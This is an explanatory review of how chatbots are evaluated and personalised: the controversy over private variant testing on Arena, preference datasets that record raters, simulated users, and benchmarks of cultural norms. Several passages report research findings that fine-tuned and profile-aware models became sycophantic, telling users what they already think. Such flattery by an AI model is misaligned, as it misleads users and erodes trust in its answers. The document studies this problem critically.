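Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied records of 2 million battles and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will make its model look better than it is, because the best score is partly luck. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

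The size of the effect depends on how many votes each variant gets. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest of their scores would on average be about two standard errors too high. Arena, in its reply, cites a test score with a margin of ±27 points, which implies a standard error of about 14. Picking the best of 27 such scores would add roughly 28 points. The margins are narrower with 3,000 votes per variant, and Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests, which corresponds to winning 51.6% of battles against an equally good model. The gain fades as new votes come in after the release.

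Arena also denied giving anyone special treatment. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year.

Part of the dispute was about definitions. Singh and colleagues calculated that fully open-source models had received only 8.9% of the data, and Arena objected that open models made up 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues counted open-weight models separately, at 29.7%. Anyone can download these models, but they don't meet the stricter definition of open source. The two shares add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

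They disagree more seriously about training on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge to score answers to 500 fixed prompts, so the result doesn't show how much human voters would have preferred the trained model. That objection is fair, but the concern remains that developers with more of this data can fit their models more closely to what Arena's visitors ask and like.

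Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, Arena still lets developers test several variants privately and shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score permanently. If Arena tested a model before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

If a developer tests 27 variants with different personalities and keeps the one that visitors like best, new votes will correct for any luck in its score. But later visitors will probably like it too, so its high score will last. Arena sees this testing as a service that helps developers find their best models. That is true only to the extent that what Arena's visitors prefer in a short blind comparison is also good for the people who will use the model.

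The experimental Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that lost rank when LMArena controlled for style and tone. In a statement that Willison reproduced in April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version of Maverick as a separate entry.

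## Preference datasets that record who the rater is

Arena's votes show which models its visitors prefer on average, and most preference datasets record little more. They keep the prompt, the replies and which reply won, but not who chose it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's HH dataset, an early example, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators. Only one annotator judged each prompt, and the data don't show which comparisons came from the same person.

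Suppose 100 people compare a warm reply with a terse one, and 60 choose the warm one. A model trained on the pooled votes learns to be warm. If all 100 have settled tastes, that suits 60 of them, and a model that adapted to each user could suit everyone. But the votes would look the same if all 100 were nearly indifferent and each had a 60% chance of picking the warm reply on any given day, leaving no individual tastes to adapt to.

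An adaptive model also has to predict each user's preference correctly. If it is right for a share *a* of the 100 users, it suits 100*a* of them, so it beats a model that is always warm, which suits 60, only when *a* is above 0.6. A model that predicts from weak evidence, such as the user's age, could easily do worse than one that treats everybody the same.

A better voting rule doesn't solve this. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) aggregates votes with a rule that can return a random mix of models instead of a single winner. With only two replies, that rule also always picks the warm one. Any rule that gives everyone the same reply leaves at least 40 people with the one they like less.

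### Three datasets and their raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first dataset, as far as its creators know, to link preference ratings to detailed survey answers from the raters. Participants first described their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held six conversations with language models: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial. In each, they scored up to four replies to their opening message and continued with the model they had scored highest. The researchers told the models to stay under 50 words, which limits the influence of length on the scores.

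In Meta's Community Alignment dataset (Zhang et al.), the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where they disagree. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a dataset from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns.

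| Dataset | Raters | Countries | What raters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Scored each reply from "terrible" to "perfect" |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Chose the best of four replies |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | US, UK | Compared two models overall and on four qualities, or called a tie |

PRISM's raters all spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English. A newer dataset, *PLURAL* (2026), has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has more for each country, even when filtered to prompts that users wrote themselves.

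### How far rankings move between groups

HUMAINE's rankings depended more on raters' age than on the other characteristics Petrova and colleagues examined. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

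To estimate these differences, Petrova and colleagues added the rater's characteristics to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, the advantage of model A over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B),

where θ is a model's overall skill and u is its adjustment for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Wins outnumber losses by a factor of e^(2η). Suppose a warm and a terse model have equal overall skill, but the warm one has an advantage of 0.2 among younger raters and −0.2 among older ones. Younger raters will choose the warm model in 60% of the comparisons that aren't ties, and older raters in 40%. If the two groups are the same size, a pooled ranking shows the models as equal.

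These shifts don't show that age changes people's taste in tone, because participants chose their own topics, and older and younger people may have asked for different things. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, and a model can move several places among them with little change in its score. Still, models do seem to rank differently on tone than on competence. Grok 3 came second for task performance but eighth for communication style.

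PRISM's rankings also changed with region. Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, while a small Llama model dropped seven among those from Asia. Some of this is probably chance, because Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings that barely separated the top ten models. But people who asked the same thing, such as whether God exists, also disagreed. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others chosen at random.

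The choice of raters can also help most people at a minority's expense. In one simulation, groups of 100 people each chose one model for everyone in the US sample. Groups of white raters tended to choose a model that gave higher average satisfaction than a representative group's choice, but left non-white participants worse off.

### Replies that raters never see

Recording who the raters are doesn't help if all the replies are alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. One person may want a reply that draws on their faith, and another may want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, both have to choose among those, and the dataset doesn't record this difference in their preferences.

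To see how often this happens, the researchers ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose between replies written to express opposing values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning or security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a model adapted only to a user's country would still give many people replies they like less.

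In English, the 21 models tested clustered at the secular, self-expressive end, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. That figure probably exaggerates the gap. Each person answered 20 of the 60 prompts, while every model answered all of them, so chance alone would scatter people's scores more widely. The main analysis also left out every case where somebody preferred an ordinary reply from Llama. People's scores clustered around balanced replies, so neither point explains why the models were off-centre.

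To get more varied replies, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned towards a particular value on these sets beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons, while those fine-tuned on ordinary sets won near 50%. An LLM judge both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn the difference but doesn't show whether people would be happier with them.

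### What empathetic raters prefer

Personality may matter as well as demographics. In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) reanalysed more than 1,300 comparisons of replies to emotional dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you are short of it yourself. The raters had also completed a questionnaire about their own cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

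Llama-3-70B ranked fifth of nine models overall but in the top two among raters with high empathy. Qwen1.5-110B, which tended to give concrete suggestions, ranked first or second among those with low empathy. Llama-3-70B used the fewest emotional words of the nine, but in the example the researchers discuss, it spent nearly half its reply acknowledging the person's feelings before giving advice. Raters with high empathy apparently liked this acknowledgement, which a count of emotional words would not measure.

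The evidence about countries is much weaker. Qwen1.5-110B's rank differed by as many as seven places between British and American raters. The paper links this to higher empathy in the UK, but its table shows higher scores for American raters on both kinds of empathy. Only 26 raters were American, compared with 181 British. At about six comparisons each, the Americans' ranking of nine models rests on perhaps 160 judgments. The raters were also reading about somebody else's dilemma, so the study doesn't show which reply an empathetic person would want when upset.

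### Taste, carelessness and unclear questions

Raters may disagree because some are careless, they want different things, or they understand the question differently. Asking the same person twice helps tell these apart. In the example with 100 people, anyone with a settled taste would choose the same reply both times. People who each had a 60% chance of choosing the warm reply would repeat their choice only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Two different people would agree 52% of the time in both cases, so inter-rater reliability can't distinguish settled tastes from random choices.

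In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. People who pick their real favourite 80% of the time would be this consistent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Choices marked "slightly better" were less stable than those marked "much better", so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" choices. This makes the data less noisy, but it also removes people whose preferences are real but mild.

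A careful rater may waver between two similar replies, so inconsistent answers to a repeated pair don't prove carelessness. Researchers can also include pairs with an obvious answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this for ratings of how similar two replies were. Raters gave identical replies the top score in 46 of 48 cases. When pairs were repeated in reverse order, their scores never changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain why raters disagreed with one another about whether two replies meant the same thing.

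| Source of disagreement | Same person, same pair again | Pairs with an obvious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | Often changes | Often wrong |
| Different tastes | Mostly the same | Right |
| Unclear question, read differently each time | Often changes | Right |
| Unclear question, read the same way each time | Mostly the same | Right |

The second and fourth rows are identical. If one rater always takes "better" to mean kinder and another takes it to mean more useful, each will be consistent, and they will appear to have different tastes. The researcher can check for this by asking them separately which reply is kinder and which is more useful. If they agree on both questions, the original wording caused the disagreement. Written explanations, like those in Community Alignment, can also reveal the misunderstanding.

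Sometimes a rating question is clear but doesn't apply to the conversation. HUMAINE's raters called a tie on "trust, ethics and safety" 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Most had asked for information and probably saw nothing relevant to either model's ethics.

### From groups to individuals

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after two years to test models trained on their earlier ratings. Each person talked to four models without being told which was which. The first was an ordinary small Llama model. The second was the same model after training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third was trained on the same ratings, but also learned a short code for each person from that person's own choices. The fourth received a written description of the user in its instructions.

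| Model | Share of first choices after one reply |
|---|---|
| Trained with a code for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on other people's preferences. After a full conversation, participants rated the individually fitted model only 1.46 points out of 100 above the pooled one, and the two didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. Kirk, Liu and colleagues suggest that people share more preferences than you might expect. The pooled model may also have adapted to individuals indirectly, because people who ask similar questions may like similar answers.

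Models given written descriptions of users were rated lower than models with no personalisation. Descriptions based on demographics alone earned an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those that also drew on people's past choices and 65 for the individually fitted model. This fits the calculation for the warm and terse replies, where a poor guess about the user is worse than no guess. But the models given descriptions also wrote the shortest replies, which explains much of the difference in ratings. They were also small, and better models might make better use of the same descriptions.

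### What a simulated user can establish

Following real people for years is expensive, so most tests of personalisation use a language model to play the user. In *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot becomes more likable as it learns about someone. They generated 50 profiles, covering 35 facets of personality and nine preferences about conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played each person in ten five-turn sessions. The chatbot couldn't see the profile and had to work out the person's preferences from the conversation.

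After each reply, the simulated user scored it from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including whether it matched the user's emotion, formality, sense of humour and preferred length, and whether it naturally brought up personal details from earlier. After the last session, the chatbot listed what it remembered about the user.

Better memory didn't ensure a higher likability score. Qwen3 recalled 43 facts per profile with 93% accuracy, and DeepSeek R1 recalled 17 with 86% accuracy, but DeepSeek scored 3.67 for likability and Qwen 2.87. Qwen lost most on length and formality, which depend more on adjusting to a person's style than on remembering facts. GPT-5 scored highest for likability and also remembered a great deal, so memory may still help a model that uses it well.

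None of the five models improved noticeably over the ten sessions. Scores rose during the first three sessions and then fell. But the later sessions were harder by design, with more distractions and more emotional questions, so the decline doesn't show that the models had stopped learning. Comparing each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier sessions would separate the effect of learning from the effect of difficulty. Asking the models to keep an updated summary of the user's preferences raised GPT-5's score by about 3% and Claude Sonnet 4's by about 2%, but didn't help the others.

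When a test uses a simulated user, the right answer is known from the user's profile. If the profile asks for short replies and the chatbot writes an essay, the test can easily detect the mistake. It doesn't show whether a real person with that profile would mind. Rahman and colleagues inspected five of the 50 profiles and thought the scores matched human judgment, but they gave no figure for agreement.

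In PRISM-X, Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play each returning participant, using that person's own survey answers. The simulated users ranked the four models in nearly the same overall order as the real users did. But GPT-4o identified an individual's favourite only 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on the favourite 69% of the time, so 69% is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

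The simulated users also flattered the chatbots far more than real people did. When they held their own conversations, they ranked as best whichever model appeared first in their instructions 45% of the time. Their conversations about emotional wellbeing were very similar to one another, while those of real people varied more on this subject than on any other. Testing emotional tone with simulated users is therefore particularly risky.

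Other comparisons with real people had similar results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too positive. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges tried to predict whether users would like parts of a personalised research report, and did no better than always guessing the more common answer. *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that several simulators may agree only because they share an error, which is also true of LLM judges.

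### Should a model fit each user?

The case for adapting a chatbot to each user is strongest when it comes to manner. A person who finds sympathy grating loses nothing when the chatbot drops it, and nobody else is affected. People also seem to want personalisation. About half of the returning PRISM participants asked for personalised guidance in their written instructions, up from 42% two years earlier. They rated it more acceptable for a model to learn from their stated preferences or ratings (74 out of 100) than to infer things from their chat history, demographics or psychology (52).

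The measured gain of 1.46 points may be too small to justify keeping a record of each person's preferences, although small models and old ratings may understate the possible gain. A model can also satisfy people by agreeing with them. Both of the fine-tuned models in PRISM-X were more sycophantic than the others, and participants rated sycophantic replies higher even after Kirk, Liu and colleagues controlled for length. The pooled model was sycophantic too, so the problem comes from training on ratings in general, not only from fitting a model to one person.

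*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles often made models agree with the user more, though not in every model. Models also tended to adopt the user's point of view more when they could infer more about the user. Someone who asks about immigration could get an account framed entirely by what they already think, and would probably rate it highly. *PersistBench* (2026) treats this as a failure when the question calls for a neutral answer and the stored belief is irrelevant to the question.

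A sensible rule would be to adapt the tone, length and level of detail to the user, but not the facts or the strength of the evidence. The rule doesn't settle every case. A religious person in mourning may want a reply that assumes their faith, and a chatbot that insisted on neutrality would be tactless. But if the same person asked whether prayer cures cancer, their faith shouldn't change the answer.

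Evaluators can ask the same question with different user profiles and check what changes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* used profiles that matched the user and profiles that didn't, which separates the effect of who the user is from the effect of having any personal context.

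## Comparing models with the norms of a society

A chatbot that accurately predicts one user's tastes can still give that user bad advice about dealing with other people. Whether an email to a boss is too blunt, or whether a dinner guest should finish the food, depends on what the people around the user find acceptable. Norm conformity concerns these shared standards, and tests of it often confuse three abilities: predicting what a group finds acceptable, endorsing the group's view when asked for its own, and acting on that view in conversation.

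A model can predict a society's norm, endorse it or follow it without doing the others. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Canadian norm against bringing up personal wealth uninvited. A model could correctly predict that Canadians dislike questions about their wealth, say that it finds such questions intrusive too, and then ask a Canadian user how much they earn. A multiple-choice test would miss this mistake because the model makes it only in conversation.

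### Giving a model a survey

Researchers usually start with a survey that people have already answered. They give the model the same questions and answer options, work out how often it chooses each option, and compare this with the share of people who chose it.

Suppose 60% of a country's people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, while the model always answers yes. The model matches the majority every time. But the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares, is

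½ × (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4.

A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the model never gives an answer that people give. If 60% of people say yes, a model that says yes at random 60% of the time has a distance of 0, but it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that always says yes. Matching the distribution matters more than agreeing with individuals when a model stands in for a population, or when researchers want to know whether the model ever gives the minority's view.

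Total variation also ignores how far apart the answers are. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that answers "agree" and one that answers "strongly disagree" both have a distance of 1. For ordered answers, researchers can use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's answers would have to move to match the country's. On a four-point scale running from 0 to 1, the model that answers "agree" has a distance of one third, and the other has a distance of 1.

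Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built an early version of this test, GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 questions from two international surveys, Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They scored one of Anthropic's models by

similarity = 1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)),

where P and Q are the people's and the model's answer shares, M is the average of the two, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over the options. The square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. In the 60-to-40 example it is 0.49 with base-2 logarithms, so the similarity is 0.51.

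The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also much more one-sided than people's. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

Asking the model how a Russian would respond made it overstate a moral judgment that its default answers had understated. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked for a Russian's response. Its answers also weren't closest to those of Russians when the questions were asked in Russian.

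### Current models on the same kind of survey

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They first asked each question in English without naming a country. Then they tried four other ways of asking and measured how much closer each brought the models' answers to people's answers.

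| Way of asking | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from [country]" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from [country]" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

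Three of the four models matched a country most closely when asked for a prediction. A study that asks for predictions will therefore tend to make a model look better matched to a country than one that asks for the model's own view. Asking for a prediction helped most on religion. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

GPT-5.4's average distance was still 0.270 when it was predicting, but part of that is unavoidable. The totals imply that each model gave one answer per question, country and way of asking, and where people split 60 to 40, any single answer is at least 0.4 away. Gemini's result excludes the 21% of questions for which it gave no usable answer.

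Researchers' other choices can also create a gap. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that some evaluations use greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most probable answer. A model with probabilities of exactly 60% for yes and 40% for no would then answer yes every time, and the distance of 0.4 would come entirely from the decoding setting. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether such survey results are stable, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They found significant limitations.

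### Predicting everyday manners

Most of those questions concern politics, religion and morality. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary behaviour instead. The researchers combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, crying or reading, with 15 situations, such as being at a job interview or on a bus, to make 555 scenarios. 555 American participants each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of each scenario.

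GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants were further from the averages than GPT-4.5 was. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, as people's ratings were, GPT-4.5 was still closer to the averages than 553 participants. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each closer than at least 96% of participants.

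The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the model was predicting the average and the participants were giving their own opinions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus might rate it 7 while knowing that most people would say 3, and this would count as an error of four points. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they take the shared norm to be. That is probably true of spitting in church and less so of taking a selfie there. Asking participants to predict the average too would settle this. Until then, the study shows that models predict the average American view very well, but not that they understand manners better than Americans do.

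The models also made similar mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.43, presumably because they were thinking of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude's and Gemini's estimates were also too low. The correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so a panel of LLM judges could agree that a harmless act was rude.

### Differences between societies

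In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, three of the same researchers then looked beyond the United States (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). They used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for every scenario.

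The models' estimates varied far too little between societies, with a spread only 43% to 49% of the real one. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the average scenario, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ on kissing and flirting.

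This is compatible with the American result. Laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral almost everywhere, so a model can do well within one society by learning what most societies share. Judging whether Algerians or Saudis object more to a particular behaviour requires different knowledge. None of the four models recovered the measured differences between those two countries, in English or in Arabic. Eriksson and colleagues tried using the local language in 16 societies, and it helped only modestly.

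They also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth, those estimates were the second closest. But the ratings weren't especially close to Americans' survey answers, so the default seems to reflect the models' estimates of American norms more than the norms Americans reported. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar flattening on broader values, with the models' profiles of different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale.

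### Tests of etiquette

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can apply a norm to a particular case. GPT-4 wrote the test's roughly 2,600 short stories from rules of etiquette for 75 countries in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. In one story, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he liked the meal. The model must answer yes, no or neither when asked whether this was acceptable.

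The model gets one of three levels of context with each story. The most helpful states the rule, which in this example is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance. Another gives only the country, Egypt, and a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort. The hardest gives only the country. The best models in 2024 scored below 82% even when given the rule, while two graduate students scored 95.6% on a sample of 480 stories.

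*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and a corrected version of the stories. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8% when given the rule, 71.5% when given the country and value, and 65.3% when given only the country. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.5%, 62.6% and 55.9%. Current models can evidently apply a rule they are given, but their lower scores without it suggest that they don't know the rules of particular countries.

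Much of the fall comes from the test itself. In 797 of the 2,615 stories the right answer is "neither", because the story is paired with a rule from another culture that doesn't apply to it. A model given only the country isn't shown that rule, so it can't tell that the rule is irrelevant. Gemini got none of these stories right with the country alone, so its 65.3% came entirely from the other 1,818 stories, and it must have judged about 94% of those correctly.

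Singh and colleagues recommend asking separately whether a norm applies and whether the behaviour follows it. They score each question on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the seven models were given only the country instead of the full rule, their average score fell from 0.63 to 0.05 on whether the norm applied, but only from 0.88 to 0.53 on whether the behaviour followed it. The small open models also tended to say a norm didn't apply when the behaviour broke it, so weaker models don't fully separate the two judgments even when asked about each one.

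### Norms in open conversation

NormAd tests whether a model can judge a character's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues used the same norms to test how models themselves behave in conversation. They distinguish norms between people, such as those about leaving food on a plate, from norms that apply to the chatbot's own manner, such as not prying. A model can break the first kind by giving bad advice. They wrote 40 prompts for each norm, some designed to lead the model to break it, and used an LLM judge to find violations.

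When the prompt didn't name a country, Gemini 2 Flash encouraged users to break norms for dealing with other people in 22% of cases and broke norms for its own manner of responding in 23%. The rates were 15% and 11% for GPT-4o, and 4% and 5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Naming the country lowered the rate at which Gemini encouraged users to break norms to 16% but raised Claude's to 7%. All three models broke fewer norms for countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea.

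These figures are best read as a demonstration. The models are old, and the researchers say that human experts still need to check the judge. People may also hold chatbots to different standards than they hold each other to, for example by expecting more deference, and existing collections of norms include few written for chatbots.

A newer test, *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), has an agent meet simulated characters repeatedly and compares the norms the agent infers with the real ones. The simulation introduces errors of its own, so the evaluators have to check whether a character describes the agent doing something polite, such as finishing its fruit, that the agent never did.

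### Matching the emotions of a group

*Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines *affective alignment* as the match between a model's emotional and moral tone and that of a group. People who hold the same opinion can express it in very different tones. The paper compares two supporters of masks, one who calls each mask a badge of honour and another who mourns the lives lost without them. An opinion survey would not distinguish between them.

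"Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?" compares tweets by American liberals and conservatives about COVID-19 and abortion with tweets that 36 models wrote on the same topics. Classifiers scored every tweet for 11 emotions, such as anger and optimism, and for moral themes, such as care and loyalty. Affective alignment is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution of emotions or moral themes and the group's, averaged over topics. For emotions, the measure also counts similar feelings, such as joy and love, as partial matches.

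The benchmark was how closely liberals matched conservatives. Nearly all the models were further from both groups than the groups were from each other. Every model was closer to liberals on COVID-19, but there was no significant difference on abortion. Asking for a tweet from a liberal or conservative viewpoint improved the match for most chat models, but nearly all stayed below the benchmark, and the liberal lean on COVID-19 remained.

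Part of the explanation is that the models sounded too cheerful. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model expressed much less anger and disgust than people did, and much more optimism. It is hard to call this a failure, because people who tweet about abortion are probably angrier than most people who share their politics, and few users would want a chatbot to copy them. He and colleagues say that whether a close match is desirable depends on the application. A close match would matter for a model that simulates public debate, or one that moderates it and has to recognise what each side finds offensive.

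Affective alignment also differs from emotional resonance. A model could reproduce a group's mix of anger and hope exactly and still reply angrily to someone who needed comfort. Since the models date from 2023 or earlier, the study is better evidence for the method than for the emotional tone of current models.

### Asking the public what a model should do

Surveys and tweets record how people judge one another or politics, but a developer can also ask people directly how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on which people were likely to disagree, ranked four replies to each, and explained the ranking.

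OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of replies, a random ranking would agree with people half the time. GPT-5 was also trained on human preference data, so it might have agreed with people almost as often without the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the rankings. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec would show how much of the agreement is due to the Spec.

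The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a model looked for patterns and tested whether a new wording would bring the rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. Only the second method found that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's ways of getting public feedback.

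### Whose norms count

Everyone in OpenAI's survey could read English, and the ratings from 90 societies came mostly from students. Any sample leaves some people out, and averaging over a country also hides the views of people in the sample who differ from the average.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, in 29 European countries and Israel. To score each question, it divides the gap between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracts the result from 1. On average, the models were closer to people who were richer, better educated and less religious. Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians scored about 0.05 lower than Protestants, and Bulgarians 0.09 lower than Swedes.

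Those differences are small compared with the differences between models, whose overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. But the measure favours models that avoid taking sides. On a five-point scale, a middle answer is never more than two points from anyone's, so it always scores at least 0.6, while an answer at one end can score as low as 0.2. The two models with the highest scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, both tended to give middle answers.

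One reply to the objection is that countries are still a useful unit. Wightman and colleagues found that a person's country alone explained at least as much of the variation in scores as 15 social characteristics together, including income, education and religion. Adjusting for the make-up of each population hardly reduced the differences between countries. But country and characteristics combined explained only 28% to 43% of the variation. An evaluator should therefore name the group and also publish separate results for the smaller groups within it.

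### Whether the majority is right

GlobalOpinionQA includes the statement that men make better business executives than women. In a country where most people agree with it, a model gets a higher score by agreeing too. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples explain part of the gap between models and religious respondents, because most models either refuse to answer them or support equal rights. A developer could narrow that gap and raise a model's score by making the model less supportive of gay people.

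The usual reply is that these scores only describe how closely a model matches a society's norms. Wedgwood and colleagues write that a high score doesn't make a model morally correct, and that survey answers aren't a social ideal. This is a good answer as long as nobody trains a model to raise the score or uses it to rank models, but benchmarks encourage people to do both.

A better reply distinguishes manners from morals. If Egyptian hosts take an empty plate as a sign that they served too little, then emptying it is impolite in Egypt, and the majority can't be wrong about that. But whether women make worse executives doesn't depend on how many people think so. The same goes for whether someone treated their sister badly, which is a difficulty for experiments that use Reddit users' verdicts as the benchmark of wrongdoing. Many norms fall in between, such as those about how women should dress,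 which some people see as etiquette and others as oppression.

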